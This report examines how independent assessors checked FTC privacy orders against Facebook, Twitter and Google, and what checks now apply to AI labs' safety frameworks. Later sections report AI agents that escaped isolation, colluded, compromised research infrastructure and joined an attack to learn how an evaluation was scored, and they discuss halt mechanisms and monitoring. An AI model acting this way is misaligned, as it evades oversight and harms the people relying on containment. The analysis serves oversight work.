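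FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments, which a 2011 order also required of Google. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, as saying that auditors would "make sure they are actually meeting the commitments" in the companies' privacy policies.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) as its assessor. In 2014, during PwC's first two-year assessment period, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect data on the people who took it and on their Facebook friends. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data from the quiz to Cambridge Analytica, and The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook then asked for the data to be deleted, without telling the FTC, and accepted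 written assurances that it had been, much as the FTC later accepted sworn statements about deleted models.

PwC's next report, which covered the two years to February 2017, again found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although a national newspaper had published the central facts during that period. In March 2018, The New York Times and The Observer reported that copies of the data still existed. Their sources included Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

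Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee, said he had tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use the company's contractual right to audit outside developers.

### What the assessors checked

Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC and later joined Google's rival DuckDuckGo, explains how a clean report was possible. Google and Facebook both chose a type of review that accountants call an attestation engagement. (The term refers to the accountant's review, as opposed to a company's own sworn statement.) It works in three steps:

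1. Management writes "assertions" about its privacy program, such as that it has a process for identifying risks, and chooses the criteria for judging them.
2. The assessor looks for evidence that the listed controls exist and operate. An interview with an employee can count as a test.
3. The assessor gives an opinion on the controls, measured against management's own description of the program.

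IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* uses "audit" to mean measuring a company against criteria fixed in advance. An assessment instead certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. PwC apparently conceded this distinction to The New York Times.

For example, an assessor might confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor would try to create an account with a weak one. For Facebook, an assessor could confirm that its contracts with developers protected privacy. An auditor would have picked some apps, listed the data each one received, and asked where that data went. Gray found no sign in the public versions of either company's assessments that the assessors had mapped where personal data flowed.

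The reports on Google were similar. They covered seven general points, including whether Google had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The public version of the first report was 22 pages long, for a company with about 30,000 employees. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, asked how such a short document could cover all of Google's products. During the period the report covered, Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its tracking, then tracked them anyway. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for this conduct. The public version of the report doesn't mention the tracking.

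Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* summarizes Hoofnagle's wider concern that regulators rely on monitoring because the fines they can impose are too small to change how the largest companies behave. If the monitoring is also weak, regulators have very few other ways to influence these companies.

A review's reliability depends on who writes the criteria and whether the reviewer tests the system itself, so calling this one an audit would not have fixed it. Gray accepts that a sufficiently detailed attestation engagement would look much like an audit. She also notes that inspectors from the US accounting regulator reported serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits they examined in 2011, including too much reliance on what management said.

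### The $5 billion order and a second assessor

In July 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misrepresenting how much control users had over their data and what data it gave to outside developers, and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. The government also alleged that Facebook had asked users for their phone numbers for a security feature without saying it would use them for advertising. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order (FTC, 2024), which took effect in April 2020.

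Facebook now had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The FTC also now required the assessor to do independent sampling and testing instead of relying primarily on management's assertions.

Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti, and the government approved it. Protiviti's first report, on the six months to April 2021, found that the main foundations of a privacy program were in place but that "substantial additional work" was needed. The FTC grouped the gaps into ten areas, including risk assessment, oversight of outside developers and employee training, and described them in about a thousand numbered paragraphs. Nearly all the details are blacked out in the public version.

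The comparison is close to a natural experiment because Facebook selected both firms, yet PwC found effective controls and Protiviti found gaps almost everywhere. The new rule on evidence probably explains part of the difference. But the 2020 order also demanded much more of Facebook, the program Protiviti examined was only six months old, and Protiviti knew that PwC's reputation had suffered.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again. Besides citing Protiviti's findings, it alleged that Facebook had broken two promises. Facebook had said in April 2018 that apps would stop receiving a user's private data if the user hadn't opened them for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. It had also told parents that children could use Messenger Kids only with contacts the parents had approved, but coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children into group chats and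 video calls with people their parents hadn't approved.

Most of this conduct came before the 2020 order, so it is better evidence about the first period of oversight than the second. American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* also objects that the FTC relied on a 2021 report, the first of a series produced every two years, when a newer one was probably due within months. The criticism is reasonable, since a first review of a new program can be expected to find gaps. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and later filed a 179-page response.

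The FTC's proposal would stop Meta from profiting from data on users under 18. It would also bar new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. A single unfavorable opinion could therefore hold up every product launch, which would give the assessor, a firm that Meta pays, real power but also put it under enormous pressure.

### Three and a half years of argument about jurisdiction

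Meta went to court in May 2023 to stop the FTC from changing the order. Much of the litigation since then has been about who may change the order rather than whether Meta broke it. Judge Timothy Kelly had approved the 2020 settlement with the FTC's order attached as an exhibit. He ruled in November 2023 that he had not kept jurisdiction over the settlement, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. An appeals court reversed him in May 2025 and sent the case back.

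The case then paused from August to December 2025, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). In April 2026 the government argued that Meta knew when it settled that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). Meta's lawyer told the judge in November that only the court has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Whether the judge has ruled since is unconfirmed. Meta's separate constitutional challenge has been on hold since June 2025.

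On October 21, 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that the company had deceived users about privacy and content (Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026)). The penalty was five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country, and it came twelve years after Kogan collected the data.

### Twitter

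In 2009 intruders twice misused employees' access to gain administrative control of Twitter. The FTC's resulting order, final in March 2011, barred Twitter for twenty years from misleading users about security and privacy. It also required an information-security program, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years. In July 2020 a group that included a Florida teenager exploited the same weakness, tricking Twitter employees into giving up access to internal tools and taking over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others.

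Twitter also broke its promises through its own conduct. From 2013 to 2019 it asked more than 140 million users for phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to target ads. Several assessments came due in those six years, but the public record doesn't show that any of them found the problem. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019. In May 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a stricter order.

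Three months later, The Washington Post and CNN published a complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until January 2022. Zatko alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order, that about half the staff had access to live systems and user data, and that about half the servers ran outdated software. He said that when the FTC asked whether Twitter deleted the data of users who had left, the company replied that it had "deactivated" their accounts, which is not the same as deleting their data. He told a Senate committee that the FTC was letting companies assess their own compliance.

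Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. No court has tested the allegations about compliance. But his example about deletion shows how a company can mislead a regulator without saying anything false. A reviewer who reads only the company's answers would have trouble catching this.

### Uber

The Uber cases concern a duty to explain an algorithm. EU data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. Drivers from Britain and Portugal, supported by a drivers' union and the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange, sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters.

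The drivers lost most of their claims in 2021, but an appeals court largely reversed that result in April 2023. Uber had said its staff reviewed decisions to remove drivers for suspected fraud. The court found that this review appeared to be little more than symbolic, so it treated the removals as automated. It ordered Uber to explain the removals and other automated decisions, such as how it matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Uber had to name the main factors clearly enough for drivers to understand the decisions and check them for errors, but it did not have to publish its algorithms.

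Uber's answers to two of the removed drivers were inadequate. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalty payments, which had been growing by €4,000 a day. Whether an appeal later reduced the amount is unconfirmed.

The penalties came six months after the ruling, compared with years in the FTC cases. They came sooner because the court had set a penalty in advance for each day of delay, and because the drivers could see that the explanations they received were inadequate. However, the drivers could not tell whether a fuller explanation would be true. An EU court ruling of February 2025 helps a little, because a company that withholds information as a trade secret must now give it to the regulator or court, which decides what the person requesting it may see.

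### Five causes

The cases point to five separate causes of failure.

1. The reviewer measured the wrong thing. PwC checked whether Facebook had a privacy program, and the scandal was about where the data went. The targets for Meta's housing ads had a similar gap, because they counted impressions instead of people. The FTC knows about this problem. In 2017 it alleged that Upromise, a college-savings company, had submitted assessments that were too narrow, and the resulting order let the agency approve the scope in advance.
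2. The evidence came only from the company. PwC's opinions rested on management's assertions. Uber's account of its human review also came from Uber, but there a court demanded support for it and found little.
3. The reviewer depended on the company. Facebook selected and paid PwC, its management chose the criteria, and their contract is not public. Gray suggests that the FTC hire and direct assessors while the company pays. The FTC's order against the supplement seller Herbalife goes partway, by letting the agency dismiss the compliance auditor.
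4. The reports stayed secret. The FTC published companies' own compliance reports in full but redacted the independent assessments heavily. Under Facebook's 2012 order, the company had to submit its two-yearly assessments only if the FTC asked. Even in 2023, advocacy groups wrote in EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* that they did not know the full extent of Meta's violations.
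5. Enforcement came years late. Twitter began using security contact details for ads in 2013 and paid for it in 2022. The FTC received Protiviti's report in July 2021, proposed changes in May 2023, and was still arguing over its authority to make them in November 2026.

The first cause probably did the most damage at Facebook. Even a completely independent firm with full access could have checked the same list of controls and reached the same clean opinion. Secrecy then prolonged the mistake, because outside experts who could have pointed out what was missing from the list saw only redacted reports.

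Late enforcement is a different kind of failure, since better measurement would not have prevented it, but a favorable assessment can contribute to it. Gray cites a 2015 dissent by Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, who argued that the agency should not fault the data security of the identity-protection company LifeLock when an outside assessor had approved it. If that argument is accepted, a weak review is worse than none, because it gives the company a defense.

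### Who found the failures

| Failure | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|
| Google's tracking of Safari users | An academic researcher, 2012 |
| Kogan's transfer of Facebook data | Journalists in 2015, then journalists and a whistleblower in 2018 |
| Facebook's use of security phone numbers for ads | Academic researchers, 2018 |
| Messenger Kids contacts | Facebook, in messages to parents that the press reported, 2019 |
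| Twitter's use of security contact details for ads | Twitter, 2019 |
| Data sent to apps after 90 days | Facebook, 2020 |
| Gaps in Facebook's privacy program | The official assessor, 2021 |
| Alleged weaknesses in Twitter's security program | A whistleblower, 2022 |
| Uber's inadequate explanations | The drivers who received them, 2023 |

The official reviewer found one of the nine. Outside researchers found two, both of which left traces visible from an ordinary browser or advertising account. In the phone-number case, for example, researchers gave Facebook a number for account security and then showed that an advertiser could use it to target the account's owner.

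The companies themselves disclosed three of these cases. Their engineers can see faults that outsiders can't, so an order should probably make it easy and safe to report them. Gray points out that companies had an incentive not to report, because misuse of data often goes undiscovered and reporting it invites a penalty. She suggests borrowing from US sentencing guidelines, which can reduce the fine for a company that has an effective compliance program and reports an offense promptly.

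Whistleblowers mattered most where the failure concerned what managers knew or told regulators. They are also the least reliable source to plan around. Parakilas, for example, raised his concerns inside Facebook in 2011 and 2012 but published them only in 2017.

### The case for assessments

The table includes only public failures, so it is a biased sample. Suppose a company has 100 privacy faults and its assessor finds 80, which the company quietly fixes. Outsiders later discover five of the remaining 20. The public then hears only about faults the assessor missed, even though the assessor caught 80% of all the faults.

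Assessors do find problems. Protiviti's report described weaknesses that outsiders could hardly have found, such as gaps in internal risk assessments, and it led the government to act. A regulator can also carry out the assessment itself. Ireland's data-protection authority examined Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and, by Gray's account, required 45 specific changes.

The orders also had value apart from the assessments. Although PwC checked compliance with the 2012 order poorly, the order made the $5 billion penalty possible, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice of this kind. An order can also help employees resist instructions that would violate it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he told staff to give outside writers full access to its internal systems. The FTC reported in 2024 that longtime security employees had limited the access, which kept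 the company from violating its new FTC order.

The bias in the sample doesn't excuse every failure. Sharing data with outside developers was central to the FTC's original complaint against Facebook, so any assessor should have tested it first. Protiviti still found problems in that area nine years after the first order. An assessor who caught 80% of all faults would still be failing if they missed the one that led to the order.

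Outsiders can't calculate the actual rate because the reports that would show it are redacted. The FTC could publish how many faults each assessor found, how serious they were and how many the company fixed, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

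## What have AI laboratories committed to, and who checks it now?

Facebook's managers wrote the criteria for their own privacy assessments. AI laboratories have more freedom with their safety frameworks, because they write the commitments, decide when each one applies, and can revise them at any time. Outsiders have started to check some of these commitments, mostly at the laboratories' invitation.

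The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, dates from April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines the most serious risks and the response to each. OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with new laws.

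### What the promises say

A promise to test for a dangerous capability depends on how the company defines that capability. Anthropic watches for the point when AI can automate AI research, and will consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, progress that year is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and at double the pace it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

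In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch self-reinforcing acceleration. That is a fair aim, but nobody outside the company has the internal measurements needed to tell whether such acceleration has happened.

Google tests for what it calls critical capability levels. In April it added a second set, tracked capability levels, in some areas of risk, according to a post that Google DeepMind (2025) later updated.

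Promises to keep a safeguard working are more concrete. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, separate models that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It has promised to keep these classifiers at least as robust as the first version, though it may change the details. An inspector with the first and current versions could run the same attacks against each and count how many get through. Anthropic says it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

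A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the company's filters. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes Google's stricter security standard, Security Level 2+, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry reach roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand well-resourced state hackers. Anthropic itself promises only to fund and complete ambitious security research projects.

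Anthropic also narrowed a security promise shortly before it applied. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it put the standard into effect for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the risks in question came mainly from other routes. The argument may be right, but a reviewer in June would have found the company compliant with an easier standard than the one in April.

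The promise to delay or stop has changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant rivals can make such arguments, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.

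Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* accepted that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company wouldn't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treating the rewrite as the abandonment of earlier promises. The old policy was never as firm as many readers believed, because it allowed for revision if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments.

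The new version is harder to check. A reviewer still has to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, but now also has to judge what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a firmer rule for models that reach its top risk rating, "Critical": OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The same week, OpenAI began rewriting the framework and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). To check whether OpenAI followed the rule, a reviewer would need to know when the evidence became strong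 enough to trigger it, and OpenAI decides when that is.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies.

The written promises about incidents mostly concern who inside the company is told. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, management must tell the board promptly, but the company decides whether to tell the public. Anthropic also promises to disclose noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, generally in its next risk report. It publishes these reports every three to six months.

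Anthropic deserves credit for publishing every version of its policy with a list of changes. It has published nine since 2023, five of them in 2026. In October 2024 it also admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

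A three-day delay hardly matters, and longer intervals between tests may well produce better tests. But under its housing decree, Meta could not have doubled its own time limit after missing a deadline.

### What gives a promise legal force

| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
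| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | State attorney general, with a new state office overseeing developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

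SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, so a laboratory can break the law with a claim in a blog post. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so the promises in a laboratory's framework could go unchecked until someone complains.

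Companies also choose which document counts as the framework they must legally follow. Anthropic's scaling policy leaves the requirements of SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI likewise distinguishes its Frontier Governance Framework from internal practices that go beyond the law. A company's most ambitious promises may therefore be in a document that California can't directly enforce.

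The first public accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI was "confident in our compliance", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). They disagreed largely about whether the framework's wording required those safeguards for every model with that rating or only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project needed no inside access to compare OpenAI's framework with what OpenAI published about the model, but this comparison couldn't have detected a safeguard that OpenAI had described and not implemented.

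Whether California's attorney general took up the complaint is unconfirmed.

The European Commission has the strongest right to evidence. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for technical access, including to source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the AI Act's voluntary code of practice, which gives the Commission a more detailed list of promises to check. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released and, according to OpenAI, "in some cases" to models it uses internally. That qualification matters because several of the failures in 2026 involved models the public couldn't yet use.

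OpenAI has additional duties because it began as a charity. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose its restructuring into a company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. In return, the foundation's safety committee kept the power to stop a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

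The two attorneys general can enforce these terms, but the terms mostly cover who makes decisions. The committee's minutes could show that it met and approved a release, but not whether the test results it had seen were complete. Neither attorney general has an inspector inside OpenAI.

### A court order about song lyrics

A court-approved agreement does cover one safeguard on a leading AI model. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging among other things that its model Claude reproduced their song lyrics. While the case continued, the two sides agreed on terms for the guardrails that stop Claude from printing lyrics, and a federal judge in California approved the agreement in January 2025.

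The agreement requires Anthropic to keep the guardrails it already had and apply them to new models. Anthropic may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. The agreement covers what a model does, unlike the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which covered files.

The publishers do the checking, in these steps:

1. They ask Claude for lyrics, directly or in some roundabout way, and compare the answer with the songs they own.
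2. If the guardrails fail, they notify Anthropic in writing.
3. Anthropic investigates, with the publishers' cooperation.
4. It replies in writing with when and how it will fix the problem, or states that it won't.
5. If the publishers are not satisfied, they can go back to the judge.

This works without an auditor because the people with a reason to check also know exactly what a failure looks like. The test is black-box and takes little effort. If the guardrails failed once in every 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure.

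But one failure doesn't prove a breach. The agreement sets no permitted error rate, but it doesn't forbid every failure, as New Mexico's chatbot rule does. It only requires Anthropic not to weaken its guardrails. The publishers would therefore have to show that a newer model fails more often than an older one, which is difficult if Anthropic has withdrawn the older one. They also can't see what other users ask. To learn how often Claude had reproduced lyrics for the public, they had to seek samples of users' conversations through discovery, and the two sides disputed how large the sample should be.

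### How well have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what the models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the best-known systematic attempt to check whether companies have kept these older commitments. It scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

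OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little above half. On the security of model weights the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%.)

These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero, while one with careless engineers could score well by publishing a well-written security page. Wang and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. The commitments' scope was also vague. The first signatories promised to apply them to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company could argue that a given model was exempt.

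Later scorecards have similar limits. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index and gave none more than a C+. The index relied on public information and a voluntary survey of the companies. METR's count of policy elements covers only what the companies have written down.

Companies also grade themselves, sometimes in a way that outsiders could check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that finds at least as many ways around its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic declared the goal met on October 6 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, after comparing the method with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11.

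That promise is good by the field's standards because it had a date, a baseline and a planned report. But Anthropic ran the internal system, received the bounty submissions, and decided which findings were "more substantial in aggregate". A reviewer with both sets of findings could repeat the comparison, much as Guidehouse recalculated Meta's coverage.

### The evaluators inside the laboratories

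METR has gained access to Anthropic in stages. In 2025 it reviewed an early report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. It asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions behind METR's assessment, but could not publish the answers. The checklist was in effect an attestation, although METR also saw unredacted test data and a critical internal review.

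In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research. METR updated that review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to its public report. METR published both versions of each review and described how they differed.

In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own.

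Anthropic's written policy requires much less than this. It makes external review compulsory only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is so redacted that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, decide whether both conditions hold. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. These powers are a useful safeguard if the trustees are willing to use them.

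The policy requires an outside review of compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". PwC's reviews of Facebook had the same weakness. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time and sent it to its board without checking whether the report's conclusions were right.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first assessors. OpenAI also published rules on the scope of the assessors' work, disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Google DeepMind's stated position is looser, and is that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

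The argument for putting evaluators inside AI laboratories is that outsiders have usually tested a finished model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

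Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding embedded evaluators, and that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report. According to the announcement, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their revenue shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A large consulting firm easily meets the second condition, but it could still hesitate to criticize a partner in a billion-dollar program.

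METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That should make it less dependent on any one laboratory for money, though it still needs the laboratories' permission to enter.

Legislation could supply some of the missing rules. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Whether either has become law is unconfirmed.

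### Who could confirm the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. During the pause, it said that training would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so the condition for ending the pause was OpenAI's own confidence. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

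OpenAI's internal records of computing jobs could confirm the pause. Its cloud providers might also have seen a fall in activity, but they would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had paused training or moved the chips to other work. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors more than six weeks after training resumed. They could still reconstruct the pause from the internal records, if OpenAI has kept them and includes this work in the assessors' scope.

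The company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Anyone could see that the model was late, but only people with the test results could tell whether safety was the reason.

Safeguards that use a lot of resources leave better evidence that they are in place. In August OpenAI said its new monitoring uses 20% of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An assessor could look for that use in the company's computing records, although heavy use wouldn't prove that the monitoring works.

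According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order.

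An embedded assessor could test the 35-second claim by timing a halt, if allowed to order one without warning. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they exclude the time it takes someone to notice a problem. The figure also covers the model's output, and a program that an agent has already started on another machine might keep running. The assessor would therefore need to check what continued after the output stopped, and whether the system covers every job. It is unconfirmed whether any outsider has run such a test.

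Anthropic took longer to slow down. According to The Next Web, in August it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On November 30 he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

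*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted stronger security for the weights and better alignment first. Amodei adds that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

A delay is harder to verify than a pause because it requires proof of when the work was originally planned to start. Anthropic hadn't published a start date for the run, so an outsider can't tell a six-week delay for safety from a project that was running late. Internal schedules and computing reservations from before the decision would show which it was. METR's staff, who were already in the building, are the outsiders best placed to see these records, but it is unconfirmed whether they have.

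No clause requires the delay either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it among voluntary steps that the company hopes to formalize over time. Anthropic's policy page shows that version 3.4 of the scaling policy was still current on December 2. If the company had started training in December after all, it would have broken its word without violating that policy.

Verifying the delay would also not show how much it achieved. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. The forecasters at Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

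Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The public can check this pause without help, because a general release would be visible to everyone, but can't see which customers or employees already use the unreleased models.

### Who could confirm the accounts of incidents?

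There is more independent evidence about the Hugging Face incident in July than about the pauses, because it affected another company, which has its own records of what happened on its side. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Outsiders depend on OpenAI's logs for what happened inside OpenAI.

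In a brief investigation published in August, METR found that agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that many had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Those findings concern the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI's systems recorded. METR could therefore challenge OpenAI's reading of the records, but it was less able to establish that no records were missing. In late July, METR had published its view of what questions an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and what access it might need.

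The relationship with METR became part of a dispute in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he had heard that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, the Associated Press reported.

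METR knows what the researchers told it, but only OpenAI has the file from its internal investigation. A court could order the company to produce that file if the researchers sued. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, but it doesn't obviously protect those who tell an outside evaluator. This gap is significant if evaluators are to rely on employees to tell them where to look, and it makes OpenAI's new rules on conversations between staff and assessors more important.

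California's suit against OpenAI shows how legal compulsion can add to what a laboratory discloses voluntarily. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators about three times as many agent escapes as it had disclosed publicly, though the two figures could reflect different definitions of an escape. Discovery would let the state examine the underlying records, and a trial would let OpenAI contest the state's count.

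The FTC can compel evidence before it files a case. After subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October, according to Axios. Executives testifying under oath face questions they didn't choose, unlike a company writing its own safety report. But the agency normally keeps such material confidential, so the public may learn little unless the inquiry ends in a complaint or a settlement.

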